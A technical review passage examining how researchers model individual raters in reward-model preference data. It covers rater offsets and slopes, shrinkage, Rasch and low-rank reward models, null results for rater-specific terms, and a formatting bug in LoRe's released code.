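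### Harsh raters or difficult topics?

Offsets alone reduce the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for slopes alone. Raj found that offsets reduce the error even when he shuffles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the responses. Knowing how high a person's other scores were is enough to get most of the benefit.

In PRISM, however, a low average may reflect difficult topics instead of a harsh use of the slider, and random holdout makes this problem worse. It can put two responses to the same prompt on opposite sides of the split, so an offset learned from one carries information about the topic of the other. Raj's stricter splits reduce the overlap:

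| Held-out scores | Cut in error, offsets and slopes | Cut in error, offsets alone |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, random fifths | 8.58% | 7.46% |
| PRISM, latest 20% | 7.55% | Not given |
| PRISM, whole conversations | 5.88% | 4.70% |
| PluriHarms | 9.66% | Worse than common calibration |

Holding out whole conversations removed nearly a third of the gain. That part probably reflects the topic or mood of one conversation more than a rater's lasting habits. The remaining 5.88% is better evidence about the rater, though it would still include some topic effect if a rater discussed the same subject in conversations on both sides of the split.

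The split by time gives a gain of 7.55%, which is evidence that scoring habits last beyond the first few scores. But PRISM's survey and conversations together took participants only 70 minutes on average, so this result can't show that someone who scores harshly today will do so next month.

P-GenRM predicts a person's scores with the help of prototype raters learned from the data. On whole held-out conversations, it did better than Raj's method, cutting the error by 8.13%. An offset and a slope therefore leave out some of what can be learned from a rater's history, possibly including differences in taste.

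PluriHarms has a crossed design, which removes the difference in topics. The gain there was 9.66%, also with a reward model based on Qwen, and this is the strongest evidence here against a common scale. But it doesn't explain why the scales differ. A person who rates most prompts as very harmful may push the slider far to the right out of habit, or may sincerely think the prompts are very harmful, and a crossed design can't distinguish between the two.

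Oddly, using each rater's own offset or slope alone gave worse predictions on PluriHarms than the common calibration, while using both gave better ones. Raj concludes that both are necessary. Another possibility is that each rater's offset and slope depend on each other because they were fitted together. If a rater's line starts low and rises steeply, combining that low start with the population's flatter slope makes the predictions too low.

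The paper also reports some large failures. With a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, for example, the error was 171% worse than with the common calibration. Those tests treat five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. They give reason to be cautious about transferring the method between reward models, but they are not evidence about people.

Raj also checked whether demographic characteristics explain the PRISM offsets and slopes. He tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency against each, and corrected for the twelve tests. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant, with η² = 0.018, so gender explains 1.8% of the variance in offsets. With two groups of equal size, that would be a gap of about 3 points on the slider. Even this small gap may not reflect how raters use the scale, since men and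 women in PRISM asked about different things. A rater's demographic group is therefore a poor substitute for a few of their scores. These tests don't show whether such groups differ in other kinds of judgement.

### Are the differences bell-shaped?

If a few raters really are far from everyone else, shrinkage pulls their estimates too close to the average. On PRISM, calibration with shrinkage improved predictions for 1,002 raters and worsened them for 392 (28.1%).

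This does not contradict the assumption that offsets are normally distributed, because individual estimates are worse for some raters even when the model is exactly right. A rater whose true offset equals the population's cannot gain from an individual estimate. With normally distributed offsets and a weight of 0.9, about 19% of raters would get an estimate less accurate than the population's offset, and noise in the few held-out scores would make that share look larger. A better test would check the distribution of offsets for a long tail or a second peak, after allowing for sampling error.

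Raj's evidence on the assumption is indirect. He built a formula that forecasts how much shrinkage will help on a new dataset. The formula is based on the derivation above. With the best weight, the expected squared error in an offset falls by ωτ², from τ² to (1 − ω)τ². In the invented example, the reduction is 50 at 5 ratings and 80 at 20. The formula adds the corresponding reduction from slopes, averages over raters and converts the result into a percentage of the prediction error.

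For four datasets with numerical ratings or ranks, the formula's predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed values. On PRISM, it predicted 8.43% and the observed value was 8.58%. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted 17.96%, but Raj observed 0.47%. He interprets this as a violation of the assumption that rater effects and noise are normally distributed.

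Some part of the model clearly fails on MultiPref, but the forecast's error doesn't show that the shape of the offset distribution is the cause. The saving of ωτ² depends only on variances, so skewed or two-peaked offsets would produce the same saving if τ² and V were estimated correctly. Those estimates could be wrong if errors are larger for some raters than for others, if ratings within a task are correlated, or if the steps on the five-point scale are unequal. The result gives even less reason to call the assumption contradicted for PRISM, where the forecast worked.

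*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also questions two common assumptions in psychometric models of rated tests. The first concerns the things rated, not the raters. It is that their ability or quality is normally distributed, although real distributions can be skewed or have several peaks. The second, that a rater is equally severe about everything they judge, applies directly to offsets. Someone who is strict about violence and relaxed about sex would get one offset in between, which would understate their severity about violence and overstate it about sex.

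### Scales with a few ordered categories

On a scale with five labelled answers, the step from 2 to 3 need not mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. An offset in points ignores this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a many-facet Rasch model, which works with the odds of choosing one category over the category below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = h − d − s − tₖ

They apply it to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had judged on ten questions about hate speech. Here h is the hatefulness of the comment, d is the difficulty of the question, and s is the severity of the rater. Raters with a higher s are less inclined to call a comment hateful. The threshold tₖ is the additional difficulty of reaching category k. If the categories work as intended, the thresholds rise in order.

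Human raters often did not use the scale in the same way. The dataset's creators reduced the question about genocide from five answers to two after finding that its thresholds did not work properly. The analysis merges answers on eight of the ten questions to get a better-calibrated scale. Measuring agreement between raters would not have revealed the problem. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the original questions to nine language models, the models agreed closely on the question about violence, but its thresholds were out of order.

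The Rasch model doesn't require equal steps, but it assumes that all raters share the same thresholds and differ only in s. It therefore can't represent a rater who uses only the two ends of the scale.

### Separating scale use from sensitivity to severity

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, don't assume that raters share a common scale. They assume that each rater perceives an item's severity in their own way, and that the probability of a rater giving at least a certain score never falls as the severity they perceive rises. They compute two measures by comparing a rater's scores with a reference that labels items safe or unsafe, rather than estimating an offset or a slope.

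*Weighted recall area* is the probability that a rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so it measures whether the rater tells the two apart. *Monotonic precision area* measures whether the share of unsafe items rises with the score. It adds up the rises in that share, subtracts the falls, and divides by the largest possible total. For example, if 10% of the items a rater scored 1 are unsafe, 40% of those scored 2 and 80% of those scored 3, a higher score from that rater reliably means the item is more likely to be unsafe.

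Mishra and colleagues tried both measures on simulated raters with known scoring habits. Some raters lowered some of their higher scores. This barely affected monotonic precision area, because higher scores still went to more severe items, but it reduced weighted recall area, because more of the unsafe items got the same scores as safe ones. Other raters gave severe items random scores above 0 and everything else 0. They still separated severe items from the rest, so weighted recall area held up, but monotonic precision area dropped because a 4 from these raters did not indicate a more severe item than a 1.

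The separation is incomplete because monotonic precision area also rewards using the whole scale. On a 0–4 scale, a rater who gives every safe item 0 and every unsafe item 4 makes no mistakes and has a weighted recall area of 1, but the published code computes a monotonic precision area of only 1/6. A rater who spreads safe items over 0 to 2 and unsafe items over 3 and 4 gets 1 on both measures. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that unused scores can lower monotonic precision area and advise analysts to inspect how the rater distributes their scores.

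They applied the measures to two public datasets. One contains safety ratings from 0 to 4 for AI-generated images, with separate safe-or-unsafe labels from trained raters. The other contains toxicity ratings for 107,620 online comments. In the image data, they compared 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender against the trained raters' labels. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to that of other groups. For sexual images, for example, monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters, while weighted recall area was 0.62 and 0.64. The groups separated safe from unsafe images about equally well, but a small increase in a Latinx group's score was a weaker sign that the trained raters had labelled the image unsafe.

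With the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures instead. "Sensitivity to severity" in this method therefore means agreement with a chosen standard, and a rater with a different but consistent view of harm can look insensitive. In the image data, Mishra and colleagues also represented each group by its most common score for each image, so their results can show that groups use the scale differently, but not how much individuals within a group differ.

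## Do raters differ along a few shared dimensions?

A low-rank model captures differences in taste, which offsets and slopes leave out, by giving each rater their own weights on a few shared reward functions. Three papers proposed nearly the same version of this model in 2025: *LoRe*, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues), and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues). They restrict the weights differently, and only some of their experiments used human judgements.

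### From an embedding to a choice

The model starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for a response together with its prompt. *LoRe* takes its embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers, from an existing reward model that it leaves unchanged. A matrix M with K rows then turns the embedding e(i) of response i into K scores, one for each shared reward function. Rater u's weights combine these scores into a single reward, which enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

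P(rater u prefers i to j) = σ(wᵤ · M(e(i) − e(j)))

Fitting means searching for the matrix and weights that make the observed choices most probable. *LoRe* averages the log-probability over each rater's pairs, then sums these averages across raters, so a rater who judged 200 pairs counts as much as one who judged four.

The matrix and the weights are hard to estimate because both are unknown and the formula multiplies them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the quality of the result varied a lot with the random starting values. They therefore arrange the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, and use singular value decomposition to approximate the table with a few patterns. The Bradley–Terry fit starts from these patterns and refines them.

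A new rater is much easier to fit, because finding their K weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose there are two shared functions, brevity and warmth, and a new rater's weights on them are w and 1 − w. The rater judges four pairs. In each pair, the shorter answer scores 2 points higher on brevity and 2 points lower on warmth, so the gap in the rater's reward is 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. If the rater picks the shorter answer three times out of four, the best fit has σ(4w − 2) = 0.75, which gives w = 0.77. The estimate would be 1 if the rater picked it all four times and 0.5 if the rater picked it twice, so a single choice can change the estimate a lot.

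Shenfeld and colleagues limit such swings by penalizing large weights. This pulls a new rater's weights towards zero, where the rater would be indifferent between all responses, whereas the shrinkage in Raj's method pulls estimates towards the average rater. They also choose each new pair to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In their simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

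### Why the dimensions have no fixed names

Suppose now that weights can take any value, and that Cara gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, while Dev gives them weights of 1 and 3. An analyst could replace these two functions with the blends S = (brevity + warmth)/2 and T = (brevity − warmth)/2. Brevity is then S + T and warmth is S − T, so a rater with weight a on brevity and b on warmth has weight a + b on S and a − b on T.

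| | Brevity, warmth | S, T |
|---|---|---|
| Cara's weights | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Dev's weights | 1, 3 | 4, −2 |
| Score gaps in pair 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Score gaps in pair 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A rater's reward gap is the sum of each weight times the matching score gap. Both columns give Cara gaps of 1 and 4 on the two pairs and Dev gaps of −2 and 2, so the predicted probabilities are identical, and no further choices by Cara and Dev could show which column is right. But the first column suggests that both raters like brevity and warmth to different degrees, while the second suggests that they have opposite tastes on T.

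Factor analysts call this freedom rotation, although the new axes can be stretched as well as turned. Shenfeld and colleagues state the general result that any invertible matrix can blend the functions if its inverse is applied to the weights. Their penalty on large weights doesn't remove this freedom, because turning the axes doesn't change the overall size of each rater's weights.

*LoRe* requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rule excludes many blends, including the one in the table, but not all of them. An analyst can still move the shared functions further apart and bring every rater's weights closer together to compensate, without breaking the rule or changing the predictions.

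Naming a single dimension therefore requires an extra rule for choosing the axes. Shenfeld and colleagues take the direction along which the responses' scores vary most as the first axis, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each axis and asked it to label the axis. On data from simulated raters, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match tastes the researchers had given the raters. This control shows that the method can find real differences between raters. But the rule orders the axes by how much the responses' scores vary, so the first axis need not be the one on which raters disagree most.

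### What the studies found

The table compares each low-rank model with a single reward model for all raters. AUC measures predictive accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Work | Data | Raters | Shared functions | Change from one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | PRISM | 1,286 people | 2 to 50 tried | 62.5% to 71.0% accuracy |
| *LoRe* | Reddit summaries | 40 people | 2 to 50 tried | 60.0% to 65.6% accuracy |
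| *LoRe* | PersonalLLM | 2,000 simulated | 2 to 50 tried | 86.4% to 93.8% accuracy |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | PRISM profiles | About 1,500 simulated | 6 | AUC 10–15% higher |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Attributes | 84 simulated | 8 | AUC 10–15% higher |
| Barreto and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Simulated, 500 of them new | 32 | Higher, at about 70% accuracy |

*LoRe* selects the number of functions by cross-validation, comparing candidates on data not used for fitting, but does not report the number selected, so we cannot tell from its results on people how many dimensions those people differ along.

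For PRISM, *LoRe* learned the shared functions from 643 raters and then fitted weights for 643 new ones, with fewer than four pairs per rater in both groups. The low-rank model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 71.0% for both groups. The single shared model reached 64.0% for the original raters and 61.0% for the new ones. PAL, the ideal-point method of Chen and colleagues, reached 70.8% for the original raters but only 59.0% for the new ones.

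A ten-point gain for new raters is surprisingly large for so little data. People may differ in only a few ways, so that a handful of choices is enough to estimate a new rater's weights. Or the low-rank model may have learned a better reward for everybody, with the individual weights contributing little. The published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because its shared model was fitted separately and is not the low-rank model with the same weights for every rater. Researchers have also found a fault in the released code, which the next section covers along with tests of the rater-specific terms.

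The Reddit data, in which people compared two summaries of the same post, weakly support the second explanation. With 100 training pairs from each of 20 raters, the low-rank model's advantage was 5.6 points. With 150 pairs each, it was 2.8 points, mainly because the shared model improved from 60.0% to 63.7%. These raters judged about 4,000 pairs each on average, so the data could be used to test whether any advantage remains when both models have much more training data.

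PersonalLLM is a more favourable test of the low-rank model because its simulated raters have exactly the form the model assumes. Each rater scores responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The model's success shows that it can recover this structure from 45 pairs per rater when the structure exists, but not that people's preferences have it.

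### Six dimensions of simulated taste

Shenfeld and colleagues could not use PRISM's judgements directly because their method needs many raters to judge the same pair of responses, and PRISM's raters almost never did. They instead extended the dataset with simulated judgements. For each of 2,262 controversial prompts, they took a response from PRISM and had a language model rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant. They then used GPT-4o to predict, from the survey profiles of 50 participants, which version each would prefer. This produced about 110,000 judgements.

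Using more than six shared functions improved predictions very little, at least with 40 judgements from each new rater. The singular values of the judgement table also levelled off at around six. But this result describes GPT-4o's portrayal of PRISM participants, not the participants' own choices. GPT-4o could easily reduce a profile to a few stereotypes, and the responses were rewritten to differ in ways that would matter to someone with a particular profile.

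The Attributes dataset is simulated too, with GPT-4o simulating 84 raters who were each assigned two tastes, such as a liking for formal and concise answers. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the shared functions learned from these data on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer judged 15 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. The volunteers then judged 15 more pairs each, comparing a personalised answer with GPT-4o's ordinary one. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

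Only this one of their experiments had people judge the responses, and it does not show that individual weights caused the gain. Each personalised answer was selected from a large pool of rewrites of the ordinary answer, and the volunteers may have liked the rewrites for shared reasons. A stronger test would also have each volunteer judge rewrites selected with someone else's weights.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to control how much the raters disagreed. They wrote code to measure 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and had each rater either like or dislike each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters. They gave the model only the raters' choices, not the features. With 32 shared functions and ten pairs from each new rater, it correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

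Thirteen functions could describe these raters exactly, but the model needed at least 32 to stay accurate when the raters' tastes became more varied, perhaps because each learned function captured the true features imperfectly. The number of functions that gives the best predictions is therefore not the number of dimensions along which raters differ.

Barreto and colleagues also treated eight or ten existing reward models as raters, held out one at a time, and used 50 of its choices to predict others. The low-rank model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Each reward model, however, averages the judgements of many real people. The test also included only examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so it contained more disagreement than the full data.

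Their mathematical result bounds the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population. Adding raters shrinks this bound towards zero, but adding judgements from the same raters does not. For a fixed number of judgements, the bound is smallest with one judgement per rater. But such a dataset would be useless for finding shared dimensions, which show up only as patterns across several judgements by the same rater.

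### Dimensions of responses

Some analyses look for dimensions of preference without fitting individual raters. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) pooled 550,000 response pairs, some labeled by humans and some by GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. They then used principal component analysis, as Shenfeld and colleagues did to choose their axes, to find the directions in which these differences vary most. The method returns as many directions as the embedding has numbers, 2,048 or 4,096 depending on the model, and Luo, Yang and colleagues used the first 100.

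These directions carry almost no information about what anyone prefers. If every rater had made the opposite choice, each difference would change sign, but the analysis would return exactly the same directions because it depends on products of differences, in which the two sign changes cancel. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so preferences have to come in later, when the analyst decides how to weight the directions.

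To test that step, they used benchmark categories such as humour and scientific rigour as stand-ins for new users, with five examples of each. With embeddings from a small reward model, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single reward to 90.0% with the principal components. A set of random directions reached 84.8%, nearly three quarters of the gain. With a larger reward model, the better of two random sets achieved about a third of the gain. The principal components help, but much of the benefit comes from having many directions to weight. The results don't show how people differ, because the stand-ins were categories rather than real users.

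In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) make the stronger claim that 21 categories of reasons capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". Their data are 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. They showed GPT-4o each prompt, both answers and the person's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o gave 4,469 distinct phrases, which it then grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appear in at least 1% of the choices. Clarity appears in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

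The 89% measures coverage, not variance between people. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it once as a share of the dataset and once as a share of the 4,469 phrases, but by their own counts only 2,752 phrases, or 62%, are in the 21 categories. The figure is more likely the share of choices for which GPT-4o gave at least one reason from those categories.

Such a figure could be just as high if everybody had the same tastes, or if two people chose opposite answers to the same prompt and GPT-4o attributed both choices to clarity. The analysis doesn't link choices by the same person, so it can't distinguish these cases.

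Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain why most people had preferred a given answer. The participants selected "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the participants were explaining other people's choices, and they picked from a list that included GPT-4o's explanation. The categories do describe real properties of responses, since a model fine-tuned on the choices labelled "concise" wrote answers about 60% shorter.

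A property can vary greatly between responses without dividing raters. Suppose the typical gap between two responses is 3 units in accuracy and 0.5 in formality. Every rater gives accuracy a weight of 1, while half give formality a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. The squared gaps are 9 for accuracy and 0.25 for formality, so principal component analysis of the gaps would rank accuracy far above formality. But for each property, the variance across raters in the reward gap is the squared gap times the variance of the weights. This is 9 × 0 = 0 for accuracy and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for formality, so these raters disagree only about formality.

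Barreto and colleagues tested whether features learned from pooled choices can predict individual raters' choices. They trained an ordinary reward model without rater identities, then refitted its final layer to ten choices by each new rater. The refitted model did no better than the original, whereas the low-rank model improved. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters miss the differences between them. However, the final layer probably had too many weights to estimate from ten choices, so refitting could have failed even if the features contained the right information.

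## Does the rater-specific part predict new judgements?

*LoRe*'s ten-point gain for new PRISM raters could come from their individual weights or from a reward function that fits all raters better. Reward Basis Decomposition, by Eldagla and colleagues, can separate these two explanations, because setting every rater-specific term δᵤ to zero leaves only the population term w̄.

Suppose the population's weights are 1 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth, and one rater's δ is −1.5 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Adding the two gives that rater weights of −0.5 and 0.5. In a test pair, response A scores 2 points higher than B on brevity and 1 point higher on warmth. The population term alone favours A by 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. With δ included, the difference is −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the full model predicts that this rater will choose B. Deleting δ therefore makes the prediction wrong if the rater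 chooses B and right if the rater chooses A. Over a whole test set, the change in accuracy from deleting δ is the share of predictions it corrects minus the share it makes wrong.

### Removing the individual part

Eldagla and colleagues ran the test on 200 raters from the English part of Community Alignment. Each rater had at least 50 usable pairs, and half had 225 or more. They held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing, which gave 9,010 test pairs, and another fifth for choosing settings. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 shared functions, using five random seeds for each.

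Setting every δᵤ to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, averaged over all these fits. The mean change is equivalent to about six of the 9,010 judgements.

The ± figure measures the spread across fits, not the smallest effect the test could detect. If the full and reduced models disagree on 5% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(0.05/9,010), or about 0.24 percentage points, and somewhat more if one rater's judgements are correlated. The test would probably have detected a gain of one point, but it would not have detected a gain of a quarter of a point.

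Suppose a fifth of raters reverse the population's preference on a tenth of all pairs, and pick their own favourite 80% of the time on those pairs. A model that captured these raters' preferences perfectly would gain 0.2 × 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the reversals covered only a fiftieth of pairs, the gain would be 0.24 points, and the test would probably not detect it.

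Splitting the data by turn should, if anything, have favoured the rater-specific terms. The training data could include other turns from a test conversation, so δᵤ could reflect the conversation's topic as well as the rater's taste.

A penalty that shrinks each rater's δᵤ towards zero might also have hidden a real effect. Tuning selected a strength of 10, the largest value in the original search, so the penalty heavily shrank the rater-specific terms in the main result. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at nine strengths from 0 to 16, and the rater-specific terms gave no reliable gain at any of them. With no penalty, they contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024.

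There was also no gain among raters with more data, whether they had at least 200 pairs (141 raters) or at least 250 (37 raters).

### Fitting new raters

The low-rank model should be most useful for raters who have judged only a few pairs. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared functions and the population term on 140 raters, froze them, and learned only δᵤ for each of 60 new raters. The table shows accuracy on the new raters' held-out pairs, averaged over three seeds.

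| Pairs from each new rater | Population term only | With the rater's own term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adding a rater-specific term never predicted new judgements better than treating the rater as an average member of the population. With five pairs from a rater, the term mostly fits noise and makes predictions worse. This loss of accuracy shrinks with more pairs, but even at 50 there is no sign of a gain.

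The population term, however, predicted the new raters' choices 2.9 points better than the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings (63.8%), about the same improvement as for the raters it was fitted on. In a comparison between a personalised model and an off-the-shelf reward model, this gain would appear to come from personalisation, although none of it depends on knowing who the rater is.

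On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 raters and 15,754 test pairs, with a median of 15 test pairs per rater. They scored each rater's pairs with the reward direction fitted to that rater (the list of 4,096 numbers that turns an embedding into a score), and then with the direction fitted to a randomly chosen other rater. The rater's own direction had an average advantage of about 0.00 on both PRISM and Community Alignment. But they don't report the same sweep over penalties and data-rich raters for PRISM, which has far less data per person.

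This result doesn't conflict with Raj's finding that PRISM raters use the slider differently, since offsets cancel in comparisons.

### Planting tastes that the method should find

A null result could mean that the method cannot detect differences between raters, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two planted-signal controls, in which they added known differences to the data.

The first control uses 60 simulated raters, each of whom likes some properties of a response and dislikes others. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, with versions high or low on each of ten properties. All the simulated raters judged responses from this same pool. If each rater had judged only responses written for them, a single shared direction could have predicted their choices by detecting tailored responses.

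On one split of these data, a single direction for all raters was right 52.2% of the time. A rater's own fitted direction was right 91.1% of the time, and the true planted direction was right 100% of the time. Averaged over four seeds, a rater's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's.

The second control uses PRISM's own embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair and removed its component along one selected direction. They then divided the raters into two groups, added a fixed amount along that direction for one group, and subtracted the same amount for the other. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy was 0.54 without this planted signal and 0.83 with it. Using a rater's own direction gave 0.88, while using a single direction for all raters gave only 0.57. The results were nearly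 the same whether the selected direction was random or represented a named property, such as confidence or fluency.

So 15 pairs per rater can be enough to find a difference between raters, but the planted difference was very large. It was half the median length of an embedding difference, and in 4,096 dimensions the typical component of such a difference along a random direction is 1/√4,096 = 1/64 of its length. The planted signal was therefore about 32 times as large as the typical component, and it was present in every pair from a rater. The only other nonzero strength reported is eight times as large, so the control doesn't show how weak a taste the method can detect.

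A second limitation is that the planted tastes in both controls are directions in the embedding space. Even the judgements of the 60 simulated raters are calculated from the responses' embeddings. The controls therefore show that the method can recover a taste that the embedding represents in a simple way, but not whether the embedding represents the properties that people actually disagree about. The embeddings come from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, and this training may have discarded information about some of those properties. A control that planted tastes for features of the text, such as the number of adverbs, as Barreto and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

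Eldagla and colleagues state a similar limit. Their null result concerns what this method can recover with this embedding and these data, and does not show that individual tastes are absent. Tastes could be weaker than the planted ones or take a different form. For example, one fixed direction might poorly represent the taste of a rater who likes detail in recipes and brevity in politics.

### What signed weights add

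*LoRe* requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which lowered its accuracy on the simulated raters. With a single shared function v, every rater has a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward, so accuracy was 50.9%, about chance. Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89.0% with one function because it can give a negative weight to a rater who dislikes what others like.

*LoRe* caught up at 88.8% once it had two functions. Because its weights are non-negative, it needs two functions to represent opposite preferences, while a model with signed weights needs only one. With two, it can learn v and its opposite, −v. A rater with weights a and 1 − a then has the reward av − (1 − a)v = (2a − 1)v, which is a positive multiple of v if a is above one half and a negative multiple if a is below.

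The 89% also shows that one line of disagreement explains nearly all the choices in the control, even though it has 60 raters and ten properties. Such a population is easier to recover than one whose raters differ in several unrelated ways. Even here, the method was much better at predicting choices than at identifying raters. In a related test that varied how different the raters were, about half of the recovered directions were closer to another rater's planted direction than to the right one.

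On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition did better than *LoRe* by 6.2 points. Signed weights can't explain this gap, because individual terms gave no gain on that dataset. Eldagla and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. *LoRe* predicted 99.5% of the judgements it was fitted to but only 61% of new ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for Reward Basis Decomposition. With one function, *LoRe* is a shared model and nearly matched the existing reward model, but it did worse when functions were added.

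### Is the shared part stable?

If the shared part does all the predicting, it matters whether another fit would find the same shared part. Eldagla and colleagues measured this with the cosine between two fitted population directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They used 941 Community Alignment raters with at least 100 pairs each.

Across ten random seeds on the same data, the average cosine between the fitted population directions was 0.9999. Stopping the fitting early reduced it to 0.82 because the fits had not yet converged to the same solution. Across five different splits into training and test data, the cosine was 0.86. The raters' individual directions were just as stable, but only because they were almost identical to the population direction.

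Different splits still share many judgements. In a harder test, Eldagla and colleagues divided the raters into two halves and fitted each half separately. The cosine between the two directions fell to 0.37. Yet the first half's direction predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%), and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.92.

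Two directions can differ this much and still make the same predictions if they differ mainly on properties that don't vary between responses. Suppose responses vary on one property and are all identical on a second. A direction with weights of 1 and 0 and another with weights of 1 and 2.5 will rank every pair identically, but their cosine is 1/√(1² + 2.5²) = 0.37. The directions from the two halves rank responses similarly, even though their 4,096 weights differ.

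That makes it risky to name what the population likes from the numbers. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with directions for eleven concepts, which they had built from contrasting examples written by a language model. Seven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, matched better than chance, though all the cosines were below 0.08. When a different model wrote the examples for six concepts, the average cosine between the old and new concept directions was only 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so even the sign of a match with that concept depends on which model wrote the examples.

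"Population" here also means the raters of one dataset. The direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of held-out choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model and 70.5% for the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. The two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, so these results don't show that the two groups of raters want different things.

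### A fault in the published code

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with *LoRe*, they found a fault in how it prepared the text. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list in the programming language Python. When it passed the two to the language model, a chosen answer might appear as

Add more yeast.

and a rejected one as

['Add more yeast.']

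The brackets and quotation marks alone identified the rejected response in every pair. A model could predict nearly all the judgements by giving lower scores to text with brackets, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out pairs had the same brackets, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way and discarded the 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected response. Held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the level of the existing reward model. The inconsistent formatting had also made all the shared functions converge on the direction that detects the brackets, so any "dimensions of taste" found in that fit would all have been the same formatting clue.

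They also corrected a fault that made the code load part of an unrelated internal layer as its reference, instead of the existing reward model's scoring vector. The fault affected the baseline against which the code measured improvement, and an optional setting that pulls the shared functions towards the reference. Eldagla and colleagues switched that setting off in their comparison.

They report that the *LoRe* team indicated in private correspondence that the preprocessing fault had affected the published accuracies. This account is second-hand, and the April 2025 text of *LoRe* gives the original figure of 71.0% for PRISM.

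It is unclear how the fault produced that figure. If the published experiments had used exactly the released code, accuracy should have been near 98%, and the shared model should have come close to that too, because a single direction is enough to detect brackets. *LoRe* reports 62.5% for the shared model, so the published results may come from a different version of the code. Either way, the ten-point gain for new PRISM raters isn't reliable evidence that their individual weights help. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the experiments on Reddit summaries or PersonalLLM, so the effect on those results, if any, is unknown.

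### Where personalisation does help

Other studies report large gains from personalisation, but mostly with simulated raters. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets, only one of which contains human choices. The table shows how much the raters disagree in each dataset. A pair counts as contested if any rater disagrees with the others, and as highly contested if at least 30% of raters disagree with the majority.

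| Dataset | Raters | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Raters' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

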